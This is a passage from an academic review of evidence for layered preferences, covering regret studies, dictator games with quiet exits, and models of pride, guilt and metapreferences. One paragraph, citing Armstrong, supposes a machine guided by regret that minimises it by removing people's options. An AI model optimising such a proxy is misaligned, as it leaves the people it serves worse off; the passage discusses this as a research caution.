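A shopper who swapped fruit for crisps at the door might wish the next day that they had kept the fruit. Regret like this looks like evidence of a second preference ordering. Suppose someone has only one ordering, knows what each option will be like, chooses the one they rank highest and gets what they expected. When they look back, they still rank their choice above the other options, so they have nothing to regret. If they regret it anyway, they must be comparing the options by some other ordering.

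Regret may mean only that a new preference ordering has replaced the old one. Someone who overeats when hungry and regrets it when full may have had one ordering before the meal and another after it, whereas a person with layered preferences holds both at once. To use regret as evidence of layered preferences, an observer therefore needs to know what the person regrets and whether they already saw it as regrettable when they acted.

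### Regretting luck, mistakes and aims

People can regret bad luck or missing information, as when a diner orders the fish and it turns out to be dry. They can also regret a mistake in pursuing their aim, as when someone means to watch one episode of a series, loses track of time and watches four. A single preference ordering explains both kinds of regret. Only a third kind, regret over having acted on the wrong aim, bears on whether preferences are layered. For example, a smoker may enjoy a cigarette exactly as much as expected and still wish they had not acted on the craving.

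Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, describe a similar distinction in psychology between outcome regret, over how things turned out, and process regret, over having decided badly. But process regret includes both losing track of time and knowingly giving in. To separate them, a questionnaire could ask people who regret an evening of television three further questions:

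| Question | Bad luck | Mistake | Wrong aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the series about as good as you expected? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did you watch as much as you meant to at the time? | Yes | No | Yes |
| If all had gone as you meant and expected, would you still wish you had chosen differently? | No | No | Yes |

Anyone who answers yes to all three should also say whether they already had that wish when they chose. If they did, they probably held two orderings at once; otherwise, they may just have changed their mind. *Exerting self-control ≠ sacrificing pleasure* (Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh, 2020) similarly defines self-control failures as choices that violate a more important long-term goal and that people expect to regret, whether or not the choice is for pleasure.

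Asking people how guilty they feel would be a poor substitute, because guilt, like a stated ideal, may reflect a norm the person does not endorse.

### What people regret on their phones

In a recent study of phone use, Guo and colleagues followed 17 Android users for a week with software that prompted them to say why they were opening an app and then took a screenshot every five seconds. Each evening, participants reviewed their sessions and rated their agreement with "I feel regret about this phone use session". They most regretted sessions begun without a specific goal. On social media, they most regretted looking at comments and algorithmically recommended posts. The researchers deliberately left "regret" undefined, so a high rating could reflect a dull video, a lost half-hour or a wish to care less about such things.

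Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, collected regret ratings from 21 people, mostly undergraduates, after 1,445 social media sessions. Participants also said whether they had spent less or more time than they had intended. Regret correlated more strongly with this gap (0.48) than with session length (0.20). The coefficient for length fell from 0.36 when modeled alone to 0.18 in a model that included both, while the coefficient for the gap barely changed (from 0.76 to 0.72). Regret was also higher between midnight and 10 a.m., after controlling for session length, perhaps because using the phone took time from sleep.

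People in this study evidently regretted departing from a plan more than spending a long time on their phones. But people can exceed their planned time because they lose track of it, as participants described in interviews, or because they knowingly give in. Participants also reported their intentions only after the session, so those who regretted it may have remembered a stricter plan than they had had.

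### Work and pleasure, last week and years ago

Even with better questions, an observer has to decide when to ask them. In *Repenting Hyperopia* ("hyperopia" here means excessive farsightedness), Kivetz and Keinan (2006) argued that the timing can reverse the answer. They proposed that people regret indulgence soon afterwards but regret restraint in the long run. Keinan and Kivetz describe a series of experiments on this in a longer working paper with the same title.

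In one study, 63 people at an airport and in city parks recalled a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. Keinan and Kivetz randomly assigned each person to recall choosing either work or pleasure, either in the past week or at least five years ago. Participants then rated their present feelings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What they had chosen | Feeling | Last week | At least five years ago |
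|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Regret | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Work | Missing out | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Pleasure | Regret | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Pleasure | Guilt | 3.4 | 1.7 |

People regretted recent choices about equally whether they had chosen work or pleasure, but they regretted old choices much more when they had chosen work. Memory may explain some of this difference, because someone trying to recall a decision from years ago will more readily remember missing a wedding for work than spending an ordinary evening at the office.

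Another experiment reduced this problem by specifying the event. A week after the winter break, 69 students thought about either that break or the one a year earlier. They rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with three statements such as "I should have traveled more" and three such as "I should have studied more". Keinan and Kivetz subtracted the average rating for the responsible statements from the average for the indulgent ones. The difference was −0.5 for the recent break and +0.7 for the earlier one, so students thinking about the recent break wished more strongly that they had been responsible, while those thinking about the earlier break wished more strongly that they had enjoyed themselves. The wish to have indulged more was even stronger among 24 alumni who had graduated 40 years earlier.

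Neither experiment followed the same person's regret over time. Students just back from a break also have a term's work ahead of them, which may make them wish they had studied. Another possible explanation is that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term, as Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found in 1995. Someone who worked through a party may come to think of it as a failure to go. Keinan and Kivetz tried to exclude this explanation by mostly comparing two courses of action, such as working and celebrating, but they accept that it could contribute when people see the choice as whether or not to indulge.

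They also limit their claim to dilemmas in which both options have real value. They distinguish these from lapses, in which people give in although they can see that they shouldn't, and expect that regret over some lapses, such as years of smoking, may last. Lapses are the clearest candidates for choices that go against an ordering people endorse, so the experiments provide little evidence about the cases that matter most here.

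However, the results show that regret is an unreliable guide to which ordering ranks higher in dilemmas. An observer would conclude from students' regrets about last week's break that they endorse studying, but from their regrets about last year's that they endorse travel.

### Whether later regret is better informed

One could reply that the later view deserves more weight because people know more by then. After five years, they know whether the extra work made any difference. They can also see that they put off one holiday after another, which they could not have seen from any single decision.

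But if new information explains the regret, the regret is no longer evidence of layered preferences. If a woman regrets working through a summer only because her employer later went bankrupt, she regrets her bad luck, and a single preference ordering can explain that. The reply helps only if people become better judges of their aims as well as better informed.

People's expectations of regret can change without new information. Keinan and Kivetz asked train travellers to imagine choosing between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Only 27% expected to regret the fruit salad more if they looked back after one day, but 78% did if they looked back after five years. When the question gave no date, 24% did, which suggests people normally think of short-term regret.

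The same change of perspective affected a real choice. In *Remedying Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz had 122 students choose between two lottery prizes, a $30 drugstore voucher and a year's subscription to an entertainment magazine. Of those who first considered which choice they would regret more in ten years, 68% chose the magazine, compared with 34% of those who considered which they would regret more the next day and 40% of those who did not consider regret. Keinan and Kivetz also report that thinking about long-term regret led people at a shopping mall to buy more pleasurable things and to spend more.

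Looking further ahead may still have improved these decisions by drawing people's attention to something they had neglected. When explaining their predictions, 42% of the students who looked ten years ahead mentioned things like enjoying life and creating memories, and none of those who looked one day ahead did. But people who look far ahead can also overlook harm. One slice of cake has no noticeable effect on anyone's health five years later, but if Keinan and Kivetz had asked about eating cake every day for five years, many people might have expected to regret it. An observer who sides with the later view needs a reason to think it should govern, and regret was supposed to provide that reason.

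### Fewer options, less regret

People who expect regret can also try to avoid it, which can make a single preference ordering look layered. *Anticipating Regret* (Sarver, 2008) gives the example of a diner who chooses a restaurant and later orders a dish, before finding out which dish they would have enjoyed more. In one of two equally likely cases, beef is worth 4 to them and chicken 1. In the other, beef is worth 2 and chicken 4. Beef is worth 3 on average and chicken 2.5, so the diner orders beef wherever it is available.

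If chicken was also on the menu, half the time the diner will discover that chicken would have been better by 2. Sarver subtracts this shortfall multiplied by a number K, the strength of the person's regret. The average loss is 0.5 × 2 × K = K, so the menu with both dishes is worth 3 − K. If K is 0.25, the three menus are worth 3 (beef only), 2.75 (both) and 2.5 (chicken only). The diner would rather go to the restaurant that serves only beef, although they would also order beef at the one that serves both.

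A diner who is tempted by chicken can value the menus in exactly the same way. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, let beef have u = 3 and v = 0, and let chicken have u = 2.5 and v = 0.25. With both dishes on the menu, the highest u + v is 3, for beef, and the highest v is 0.25, so the menu is again worth 2.75. Both diners order beef whenever they can and would give up as much as 0.25 to have the chicken removed, one because they find it hard to resist and the other because they fear discovering that they ordered the wrong dish. Some of the participants who wanted Toussaert to remove the story may likewise have feared finding out that it was worth more than the $2 they would lose by reading it.

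This match fails when regret is stronger. If K is 1, the menu with both dishes is worth 2, less than either dish alone, which violates set betweenness. But a person who faces several temptations at once can still rank menus this way. Sarver proves that a model with several temptations fits exactly the same rankings of menus as a model in which the strength of regret varies with how things turn out. Observing what people choose from the menus doesn't distinguish the models either, because matching models predict the same choices.

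The diner might also regret choosing the beef-only restaurant. Sarver allows for this and shows that rankings of menus then understate regret about the dish. If the strength of regret is 0.5 for the dish (K) and 1 for the restaurant, an observer will estimate K as 0.5/(1 + 1) = 0.25.

Sarver concludes that only additional information could separate regret from temptation. An experimenter could, for example, vary whether people will find out what they missed. This should matter to someone who fears regret, but much less to someone who is only tempted.

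### Regret as an assumption about what people want

Stuart Armstrong, who studies how machines might learn human values, argues that an observer has to add the assumption that regret is accurate, because behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how well they pursue it. In his example, someone receives either a sword or a phone by chance, and would say they were happy with the sword but unhappy with the phone. They may want the sword more, or they may just like saying these things. An observer who assumes that expressions of regret are accurate can conclude that the person wants the sword more.

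The person could still be irrational, since they might have wanted to hide their wish for the sword and failed. But if people regularly try to get what they say they want, the simplest explanation is that they want it and act sensibly. Armstrong accepts that this assumption sometimes fails, for example when someone thanks a relative for a present, and suggests asking people which of their regrets are genuine.

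The person in this example did not choose the gift, so their regret concerns luck. Armstrong also says that when people regret a decision they knew was wrong when they made it, the regret helps them to see themselves as partly irrational. His model gives each person a single set of wants, so the decision has to count as bad planning in it. On a layered account, the person may have planned well to get something they wish they did not want. Both descriptions fit the regret, even if the observer assumes that it is accurate.

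Armstrong also warns that a machine guided only by regret would minimise it. In Sarver's example, the machine could do so by leaving only chicken on the menu. The diner would never regret an order, but with K at 0.25 they would be worse off than if both dishes were available.

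## Paying to avoid a chance to share: moral choice in dictator games

People may avoid a situation in which they would feel obliged to help someone else. Someone who crosses the street to avoid a beggar seems to recognise a principle and to prefer not to face it. This case is closer to commitment in Sen's sense than the earlier ones, because the principle conflicts with self-interest.

Economists study this conflict with the dictator game. One participant, the dictator, receives some money and divides it with an anonymous recipient, who must accept the result. They play only once, so generosity earns the dictator nothing. Dictators still give away 20% to 30% on average, which suggests that they care about the recipient or about fairness. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) suspected that many dictators give only because the recipient knows there is money to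 divide.

### Nine dollars and a quiet exit

In their first study, 40 students divided $10 in whole dollars, knowing that the recipient would then read the full instructions. After the students had written down a division, but before any recipient had heard of the game, the experimenter unexpectedly offered to let them take $9 and leave instead. If they accepted, the recipient would get nothing and never learn about the game.

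Eleven of the 40 dictators accepted, though nobody who cares only about how much money each person gets should do so. A selfish dictator does better by keeping all $10, and one with any concern for the recipient does better by keeping $9 and giving them $1.

Dana and colleagues then repeated the study alongside a private version, in which recipients never learned about the game even if the dictator stayed. Any gift came with a note thanking them for their time and mentioning an additional payment.

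| | Left, of those who had planned to give | Left, of those who had planned to keep everything | Left, of all dictators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 9 of 27 | 2 of 13 | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| Repeat | 8 of 16 | 1 of 5 | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Private version | 0 of 13 | 1 of 11 | 1 of 24 (4%) |

Across the two ordinary versions, 20 of 61 dictators (about a third) left. Of the 43 who had planned to give something, 17 paid a dollar to withdraw the gift.

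The private version also addresses a problem seen with the gym contracts, that some people accept whatever a researcher offers. If dictators had left for that reason, to escape responsibility, or to shorten their list of options, they should have left just as often in the private version. The groups were small, but the difference between 43% and 4% is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

Dana and colleagues compare their results with a telephone study that Samuel Gaertner published in 1973. A Black caller told white liberals and conservatives that he had dialled their number by mistake with his last dime, and asked them to ring a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely to help if they heard the request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it.

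### What each explanation predicts in private

A dictator may leave because they endorse an ordering that puts fair division first but want to avoid a situation that calls for acting on it, in which case they have layered preferences.

A single ordering can also explain leaving if guilt or shame lowers an option's rank. David Dillenberger and Philipp Sadowski (2012) and Kota Saito (2015) built such models, in which a dictator first chooses a menu of allocations in private and then picks one of them in public. Saito's dictator is selfish at heart but acts generously to feel pride and avoid shame. A single ranking of menus that reflects these feelings can explain both the choice of menu and the choice from it.

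Dana and colleagues favour a third explanation, that dictators want to do what they think the recipient expects. In their formula, a dictator who gives m dollars out of 10 and thinks the recipient expects e dollars gets

10 − m − a|e − m|,

where a measures how much it bothers them to depart from the expectation. Suppose e is 5. If a is above 1, the dictator gives $5 and ends up with a value of 5. If a is below 1, they keep everything, which is worth 10 − 5a. Leaving is worth 9 in either case, because a recipient who has not heard of the game expects nothing. Everyone with a above 0.2 should therefore leave, including some who had planned to keep all the money.

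| Why dictators leave the ordinary game | What they should do if the recipient can never know |
|---|---|
| They endorse equal division and avoid having to act on it | Leave as often as before |
| They would feel guilty whether or not anyone knew | Leave as often as before |
| They would feel ashamed in front of the recipient | Stay |
| They dislike falling short of what the recipient expects | Stay and keep everything |

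Almost nobody left the private version, which suggests that dictators leave the ordinary game mainly out of shame or concern about expectations. If they left mainly because they endorsed a principle of equal division, that principle would apply whether or not the recipient knew. But a dictator could endorse another principle, such as not disappointing people, which would require nothing in the private version. Leaving the ordinary game would be a legitimate way to follow it.

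Concern about expectations can't explain everything either. The formula implies that anyone who had planned to give $5 would leave, but 60% of those who had planned to give something stayed. It also implies that nobody gives in private, yet 13 of the 24 dictators did, and none of them withdrew the gift. These 13 are better candidates for Sen's commitment than those who left, though sympathy would explain their gifts too. They may also have cared what the experimenter thought. A double-blind procedure removes the experimenter as an audience too. *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) used one with recipients who did not know they were in an experiment.

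An observer also cannot assume that people endorse the generous ordering. In interviews afterwards, some dictators said that one ought to keep all $10 and that others expected this. Dana and colleagues suggest that some people may be reluctantly selfish, meaning that they would like to share but think they are supposed to look after themselves.

### Norma's choices

Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber (2012) also let people avoid a dictator game and concluded that many who share do so to avoid looking selfish. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, found the same pattern in a larger online experiment. In one of their games, participants could take $2 and give their partner $2, or take $4 and leave the partner with nothing. They could also opt out quietly for a fixed sum between $3 and $5. People who had shared when they had to play almost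 always shared again or opted out, rather than entering the game to take the $4. Many participants opted out even for less than $4.

Bernheim and colleagues argue that if people have feelings about the act of choosing itself, the price they pay to avoid the game doesn't show how much the game harms them. For example, if someone is indifferent between facing a request and paying $1 to avoid it, we can't conclude that the request makes them $1 worse off.

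They illustrate the problem with Norma, a character from a 2008 paper by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Norma has to divide money between herself and a friend. She is selfish and would love someone else to hand her the whole sum, but she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she always splits it equally. If she could delegate the decision to someone who was certain to give her everything, she would still be responsible for the result, so she would refuse and split the money equally.

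Suppose receiving all the money is worth 10 to Norma and receiving half is worth 5, but being responsible for an unequal division takes away 7. She splits the money because 5 is more than 10 − 7 = 3. Half is also worth 5 to her neighbour Nadia, but Nadia dislikes unequal divisions whoever makes them, so receiving everything is always worth 3 to her. The two women make the same choices, including the choice not to delegate. But if a third party imposed the selfish division without asking, Norma would gain 5 compared with an equal split and Nadia would lose 2.

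Bernheim and colleagues call this the non-comparability problem. Receiving an allocation from someone else and choosing it oneself are different experiences, so people's choices do not show how they rank allocations that someone else gives them. Let U(A, x) be the value of choosing x from menu A. Adding any amount W(A) that depends only on the menu changes the value of every option on that menu equally, so the person chooses as before. But the added amounts can put the menus in any order of value.

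Choices between menus solve the problem only if people have no feelings about choosing a menu, and Norma does. Bernheim and colleagues prove that adding earlier choices, from a menu of menus or a menu of those, doesn't help by itself, even though she might have weaker feelings about those choices. However many stages there are, an observer can work out how people would rank allocations that others impose on them only by assuming that feelings are absent at some stage, and choices made up to that stage cannot test the assumption.

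### Putting a price on guilt

To get round the problem, Bernheim and colleagues combined choices with self-reports. They asked participants to rate how much guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction each option in a dictator game brought, or would have brought. From the choices of 2,365 people, they estimated how much weight to give each rating. Guilt, for example, made people less likely to choose an option, and happiness made them more likely to. Participants also rated allocations that a computer had assigned, using the same scales. The researchers applied the estimated weights to these ratings to compare choosing an allocation with receiving it. They expressed the results in dollars by treating an assigned $4 for the participant and nothing for the partner as worth $4, and likewise for other amounts.

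People valued an allocation more when the computer chose it than when they chose it themselves. The difference averaged $1.03 for the less equal allocations and $0.37 for the more equal ones. Judging by participants' own choices would therefore overstate how much they benefited when someone else imposed an equal division instead of a selfish one. The overstatement averaged $0.80, in games where nobody could take more than $4.

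Participants valued leaving quietly with a given sum less than receiving that sum from the computer, but $1.15 more than entering the game and openly taking it. Having an exit also made sharing less rewarding. As a result, exit choices understated how much people valued the game when they had no exit. Having to choose between $2 each and $4 for oneself was worth $4.11 judging by the sums for which people opted out, but $5.01 judging by their ratings when they had no exit. So people who paid to avoid a chance to share were not necessarily harmed by having one.

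The same difficulty affects precommitment. In a later survey, Bernheim and colleagues asked about raising the early-withdrawal penalty on retirement savings from 10% to 30%. They found that 44% of respondents thought they would be better off if they chose the higher penalty themselves, but only 19% thought they would be better off if the government imposed it. Someone's willingness to bind themselves is therefore weak evidence that they would benefit if others bound them.

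Self-reports have the weaknesses of surveys, though the researchers checked for several of them. Participants who rated the options after choosing gave much the same answers as those who rated them before, so they were probably not just justifying their choices. A deeper problem is that the method treats people as ultimately caring about their own mental states. Sen's committed person accepts being worse off for the sake of a principle, and the method does not measure that motive separately. If the motive were common, one might expect people to share more often than their ratings predicted, and they did not. But a fairness rating may express a judgement about what is right as well as a feeling, so people's principles could have influenced their ratings.

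Even if a perfect measure of welfare showed that Norma would be better off with all the money and no responsibility, we still wouldn't know whether she endorses her guilt. She might regard it as a nuisance, or she might be sorry to lose it.

### Pride depends on what one gives up

Some people want a good outcome and also want to be someone who chooses it willingly. Ji (2026) introduces this idea in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* with the example of a wife who is upset about unwashed dishes. When her husband asks why she didn't tell him to wash them, she replies that he should want to.

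The earlier draft, Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, gives the idea a mathematical form. Someone evaluates their own choices, or another person's, by an ideal ordering with values v. The act of choosing x from menu A is worth

v(x) − v(r(A)),

where r(A) is a reference option on that menu. Choosing the reference option has a value of zero, the same as having no choice. A positive value corresponds to pride and a negative one to guilt or disappointment.

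The reference option depends on the evaluator's attitude. Suppose a child can do homework, which the parents value at 10, or watch television, which they value at 0. Parents who compare each choice with the best one available give homework a value of 0 and television −10, so they can be disappointed but never proud. Parents who compare each choice with the worst one available give homework 10 and television 0. Ji calls the first attitude paternalistic and the second libertarian.

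Neither attitude explains why people are prouder of hard choices than of easy ones. Ji therefore also considers a reference that depends on how the person is expected to behave. If u is the expected ordering, the reference value is the highest u + v on the menu minus the highest u, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula.

Suppose a dictator expects to be selfish, so u is the money he keeps, but his ideal is altruism, so v is the money the recipient gets. He can split $10 equally or keep $6 and give $4. For both options, u + v is 10, and the highest u is 6, so the reference value is 4. If he can also choose an allocation that gives each of them $6.50, the highest u + v becomes 13 and the highest u becomes 6.5, so the reference value rises to 6.5.

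| Act of choosing | From the first two options | From all three |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 6.5 = −1.5 |
| $6 for himself, $4 for the recipient | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 6.5 = −2.5 |
| $6.50 each | Not available | 6.5 − 6.5 = 0 |

With two options, the dictator can be proud of giving up a dollar to be fair. The third option, $6.50 each, is better for both people, but he gives up nothing by choosing it and so takes no pride in it. He might even prefer not to have that option. If each dollar he keeps is also worth 0.5 to him as an outcome, choosing $5 each from the short menu is worth 3.5 (2.5 for the money and 1 for pride), while choosing $6.50 each from the long menu is worth 3.25. He would then prefer the short menu, giving up $1.50 and depriving the recipient of the same amount to preserve his pride. Ji shows that Saito's model never produces this preference, because in that model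 pride cannot outweigh a better outcome for everyone.

### Three ways to test the prediction

Ji first proposes letting dictators choose their menu in private. If a dictator removed the $6.50 allocation, it would be hard to explain his choice as avoiding temptation or guilt, since that allocation is also the better option and he would have taken it. But as in Norma's case, the problem is that a dictator who would enjoy the shorter menu might still keep the longer one, because he would feel responsible for throwing money away.

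The second test avoids it by having a computer assign the menus and estimating welfare with Bernheim and colleagues' ratings method. The prediction is that some dictators will be better off choosing $5 each from the short menu than $6.50 each from the long one.

In the third test, a recipient who cares only about money chooses a dictator from several candidates, after seeing what each chose earlier and from which menu. That dictator will then choose between the fair and the selfish division. The recipient should most want a candidate who chose the fair division when both were available, and least want one who chose the selfish division. Candidates who took $6.50 each, or who had only one option, have revealed nothing about this choice and should rank equally in between.

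This design lets researchers observe how a recipient ranks other people's preferences without making the recipient responsible for the division. But the recipient is trying to predict what the candidates will do, which requires no view about what anyone ought to want. The test could therefore support Ji's account of how people compare choices even if it found no one who ranks their own preferences.

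If people also care about outcomes, Ji's model can separate the two orderings in principle. The observer compares how a person ranks outcomes that arrive without a choice with how they rank the same outcomes when choosing from a menu, and the difference reveals the ideal ordering. But Norma's behaviour does not reveal the first ranking.

Calling v "ideal" also requires evidence beyond these choices. Ji points out that Gul and Pesendorfer's model is a special case in which the person compares each choice with the option that v ranks highest. Gul and Pesendorfer treat v as temptation, while Ji treats it as an ideal. A dictator who pays to remove the fair division may be falling short of an ideal, or may see the urge to share as a temptation he wants to be rid of. The same formula describes both cases, but he endorses the generous ordering in the first and the selfish one in the second.

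### Unwanted knowledge and chances to cheat

People can also avoid finding out what their choices did to others. Roy-Chowdhury (2023), in *Temptation to Consume Information*, let participants claim a $4 bonus at the risk of reducing a donation to charity. Participants then learned that they might be able to find out a day later whether their decision had cost the charity money. The information could no longer affect anything, but it might make them feel guilty. As in Toussaert's experiment, they ranked three menus: not seeing the information, seeing it, and deciding the next day.

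Almost half preferred not to see the information and also preferred not to have the choice, which suggests that the information tempted them. Some were given the choice anyway, and only a small share of them chose to look. Among those who refused, people who had been willing to pay more to avoid the offer took longer to refuse it. Response times are uncertain evidence of inner conflict, as slow food choices showed. Still, someone who only had a strong wish not to know should have found it easy to refuse, so the delay suggests that they also felt some desire to look.

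As with the employee who blocks news sites, a participant may protect an ordering they don't endorse. They may avoid the information even though they believe people who take money at a charity's expense should face the consequences.

Caliari and Soraperra (2025) extended menu experiments to dishonesty, where the selfish option is a lie rather than a refusal to give. Someone who prefers a task in which lying is impossible may fear giving in, find staying honest unpleasant, or want to avoid suspicion. Privacy would help identify the last motive, as it did in the dictator game, because someone who worries only about suspicion has no reason to remove the chance to lie if nobody could learn that it existed.

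## Revising choices on reflection

People who avoid a chance to share or cheat don't change their preferences, but others change how they choose. Albert Hirschman thought that only such changes could confirm a second-order preference, which he called a metapreference. In "Against Parsimony" (1984), he argued that if people's metapreferences always agree with the preferences they act on, the metapreferences are mere shadows, and if the two always conflict, one may doubt that the metapreferences exist.

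Hirschman was interested in how people's preferences change after they argue, with others and with themselves, about whether to smoke or how to treat strangers. He did not mean changes of taste, such as liking apples best last year and pears best this year, which need no justification.

Hirschman's test is sensible as a rule of evidence but too strict as a condition for having a metapreference. Two people may both enjoy running and run every day. If their enthusiasm faded, one would work to get it back and the other would happily take up something else. They already differ, although neither has made a choice that shows it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict may give in to his craving every time and still wish to be rid of it. He would take a cheap and painless cure if one appeared, while an addict with no view about his craving might not bother. So an endorsed ordering must be able to determine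 a person's choices in some circumstances, but it need not have done so yet. Hirschman's doubt is fair for someone who would not act on their professed standard even if doing so required no sacrifice.

A change in choices is not enough to show layered preferences either. A smoker may quit because cigarettes have started to taste bad or because the price has doubled, and a single preference ordering explains both cases.

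### An employer drops race from her decisions

In *Revealed deliberate preference change* (2023), Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze tried to specify which changes in choice reveal a metapreference. In their model, every option is a bundle of attributes, and a person's choices depend only on the attributes they treat as relevant. The person's ranking of attribute bundles never changes. They can change only which attributes they treat as relevant, and only among those they have become aware of.

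The 2020 draft by Boissonnet and colleagues illustrates this with an employer who judges job candidates by whether they have a degree, whether they have experience and whether they are Black. At first she counts all three attributes, and between two candidates with the same degree and experience, she prefers the one who is not Black. Then she learns about discrimination and becomes aware that race affects her decisions. She can now keep counting race or stop. She still counts the other two attributes because she has not questioned them. Her metapreference ranks "degree and experience" above "degree, experience and race", so she stops counting race and becomes indifferent between candidates who differ only in race.

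Each set of relevant attributes produces an ordering of the candidates, so a ranking of these sets is a metaranking, though a small one. Three yes-or-no attributes make eight kinds of candidate, which an employer could rank without ties in 8! = 40,320 ways. The model allows her at most eight orderings, one for each set. Without a limit like this, it could explain almost any sequence of choices.

To apply the model, an observer needs a full list of the candidates' attributes and needs to know which candidates the employer would choose from every menu, including ties, in each of several periods. The observer doesn't have to ask her anything or know what she has become aware of. Race is relevant in any period in which she prefers one of two candidates who differ only in race.

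### Choices that would refute the model

Suppose that only degrees and experience matter to the employer this year and next. If she prefers experienced graduates to inexperienced ones this year and the reverse next year, her ranking of attribute bundles must have changed, so the model fails.

It also fails if she returns to a set of attributes she has already rejected. In a 2022 draft, Boissonnet and colleagues describe a recruiter who at first counts only experience. She realises that men on the market have more of it, which makes her decisions unfair to women, so she drops experience and counts gender. Having questioned both attributes, she could have counted either, both or neither, so her choice shows that she ranks "gender only" above the other three options. No metapreference can explain her later dropping gender and changing nothing else, because she would be moving to a set she ranked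 lower. She could consistently drop gender if she started counting education at the same time, because "education only" was not available to her before.

This second condition is easy to satisfy when the record is short. If the recruiter picked her relevant attributes at random in each of three periods, she would satisfy it in 45 of 64 cases, or about 70%. An observer could also make the model fit by adding attributes after seeing the choices, which is why Boissonnet and colleagues want researchers to fix the list beforehand. If the model fails, the person may still have deliberated, because the observer may have overlooked an attribute or the person may have learned something new about what an attribute leads to.

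### Indifference and principle

Suppose two employers both treat Black and non-Black candidates alike. One thinks it is legitimate to consider race but that race makes no difference to how well people work. The other refuses on principle to consider it. Their choices are identical, so the observer cannot tell from them whether race is irrelevant to an employer or relevant but evenly balanced.

If both employers learn of an affirmative action policy, the indifferent one may start to favour Black candidates, while the principled one may carry on as before because she still thinks race should not count. Until then, an observer can tell them apart only by assumption. Boissonnet and colleagues show that an observer can identify the relevant attributes if every tie means that the attributes on which the options differ are irrelevant, but this assumption rules out the indifferent employer.

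The model's metapreference may also be one that few people would endorse. Boissonnet and colleagues apply a version of it to voters who count whatever makes their favourite candidate look best. Suppose an honest candidate gets 4 points for her convictions and 2 for her integrity, while a corrupt rival gets 9 for his convictions and loses 4 for his corruption. Two voters start out counting neither attribute.

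Anna watches a debate first and starts to count convictions, because that makes her favourite, the rival, worth 9 to her. When she then hears about the corruption, she ignores it, because counting it would reduce him to 5 and make the honest candidate her favourite at only 6. Ben hears about the corruption first and counts it, because that gives him a favourite worth 2 instead of nothing. When he later watches the debate, he counts convictions as well and supports the honest candidate by 6 points to 5. The two voters have the same metapreference and the same information, but they end up on opposite sides. Anna's change of mind fits the model, but she would probably be embarrassed to have it described to her.

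The model can't separate reflection from a change of taste either. A diner who loses his sense of smell may stop caring whether a dish contains coriander, and his choices then change across every menu, just as the employer's did. People in the model can also drop any attribute they are aware of, but a smoker may be fully aware of his craving and still unable to drop it. To find out whether a standard governs someone's choices, it helps to know the standard before the choices change.

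### Rules people want their choices to follow

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first found out which rules people wanted as a standard for their choices. They explained six rules of consistent choice to 110 people, mainly students at Ohio State University, using coloured circles to stand for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it determine their choices or to choose for themselves. Any of these decisions could affect their payment, so people who wanted to make exceptions had a reason to reject the rule.

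As a control, participants also considered the opposite of each rule. For example, the opposite of transitivity was that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should get C rather than A. Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in six meaningless rules to make the pairs less obvious. Between 82% and 90% of participants accepted each genuine rule, and between 5% and 15% accepted each opposite.

Participants then answered 33 lottery questions, many of which earlier researchers had used to provoke violations of the rules. Accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

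Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Both the rule and the choices could again determine their payment.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu rule: stick with a choice when the menu shrinks | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
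| Transitivity: choose A over C after choosing A over B and B over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Repetition: make the same choice every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Common part: keep a preference when a part that both lotteries share changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: keep a preference after mixing both lotteries with the same third one | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
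| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, participants changed both or made changes that did not remove the conflict. When they resolved a conflict by giving up either the rule or their lottery choices, they gave up the choices 79% of the time for the genuine rules but 36% of the time for the opposites.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's study tests whether a higher standard governs choices more directly than the evidence in earlier sections does. Participants had accepted the standard beforehand, saw exactly where they had broken it, and could either change their choices or give up the standard. By contrast, someone who states an ideal in a survey never has to reconcile it with a contrary choice, and a shopper who switches from fruit to crisps has not said which choice should prevail.

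However, the standard they upheld is weak. The menu rule, for example, requires only that choices fit some single ordering, and gives no reason to prefer one ordering to another. A person who revises their choices to satisfy it wants to have one ordering but may have no view about which one. They may have no view about how cautious to be with money, for instance.

### Why moral standards are harder to test

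A researcher can show that someone has broken the menu rule without knowing what that person values. If the rule were "divide money fairly", participants could reasonably disagree about whether keeping $6 and giving $4 breaks it.

Following a moral rule also tends to require a sacrifice. A dictator who accepts the fairness rule, keeps everything and then leaves the conflict unresolved may not take the rule very seriously, or he may take it seriously but think that following it means giving up too much. The lottery questions require no such sacrifice for someone else's benefit, so reluctance to make one is a less likely explanation for keeping a choice.

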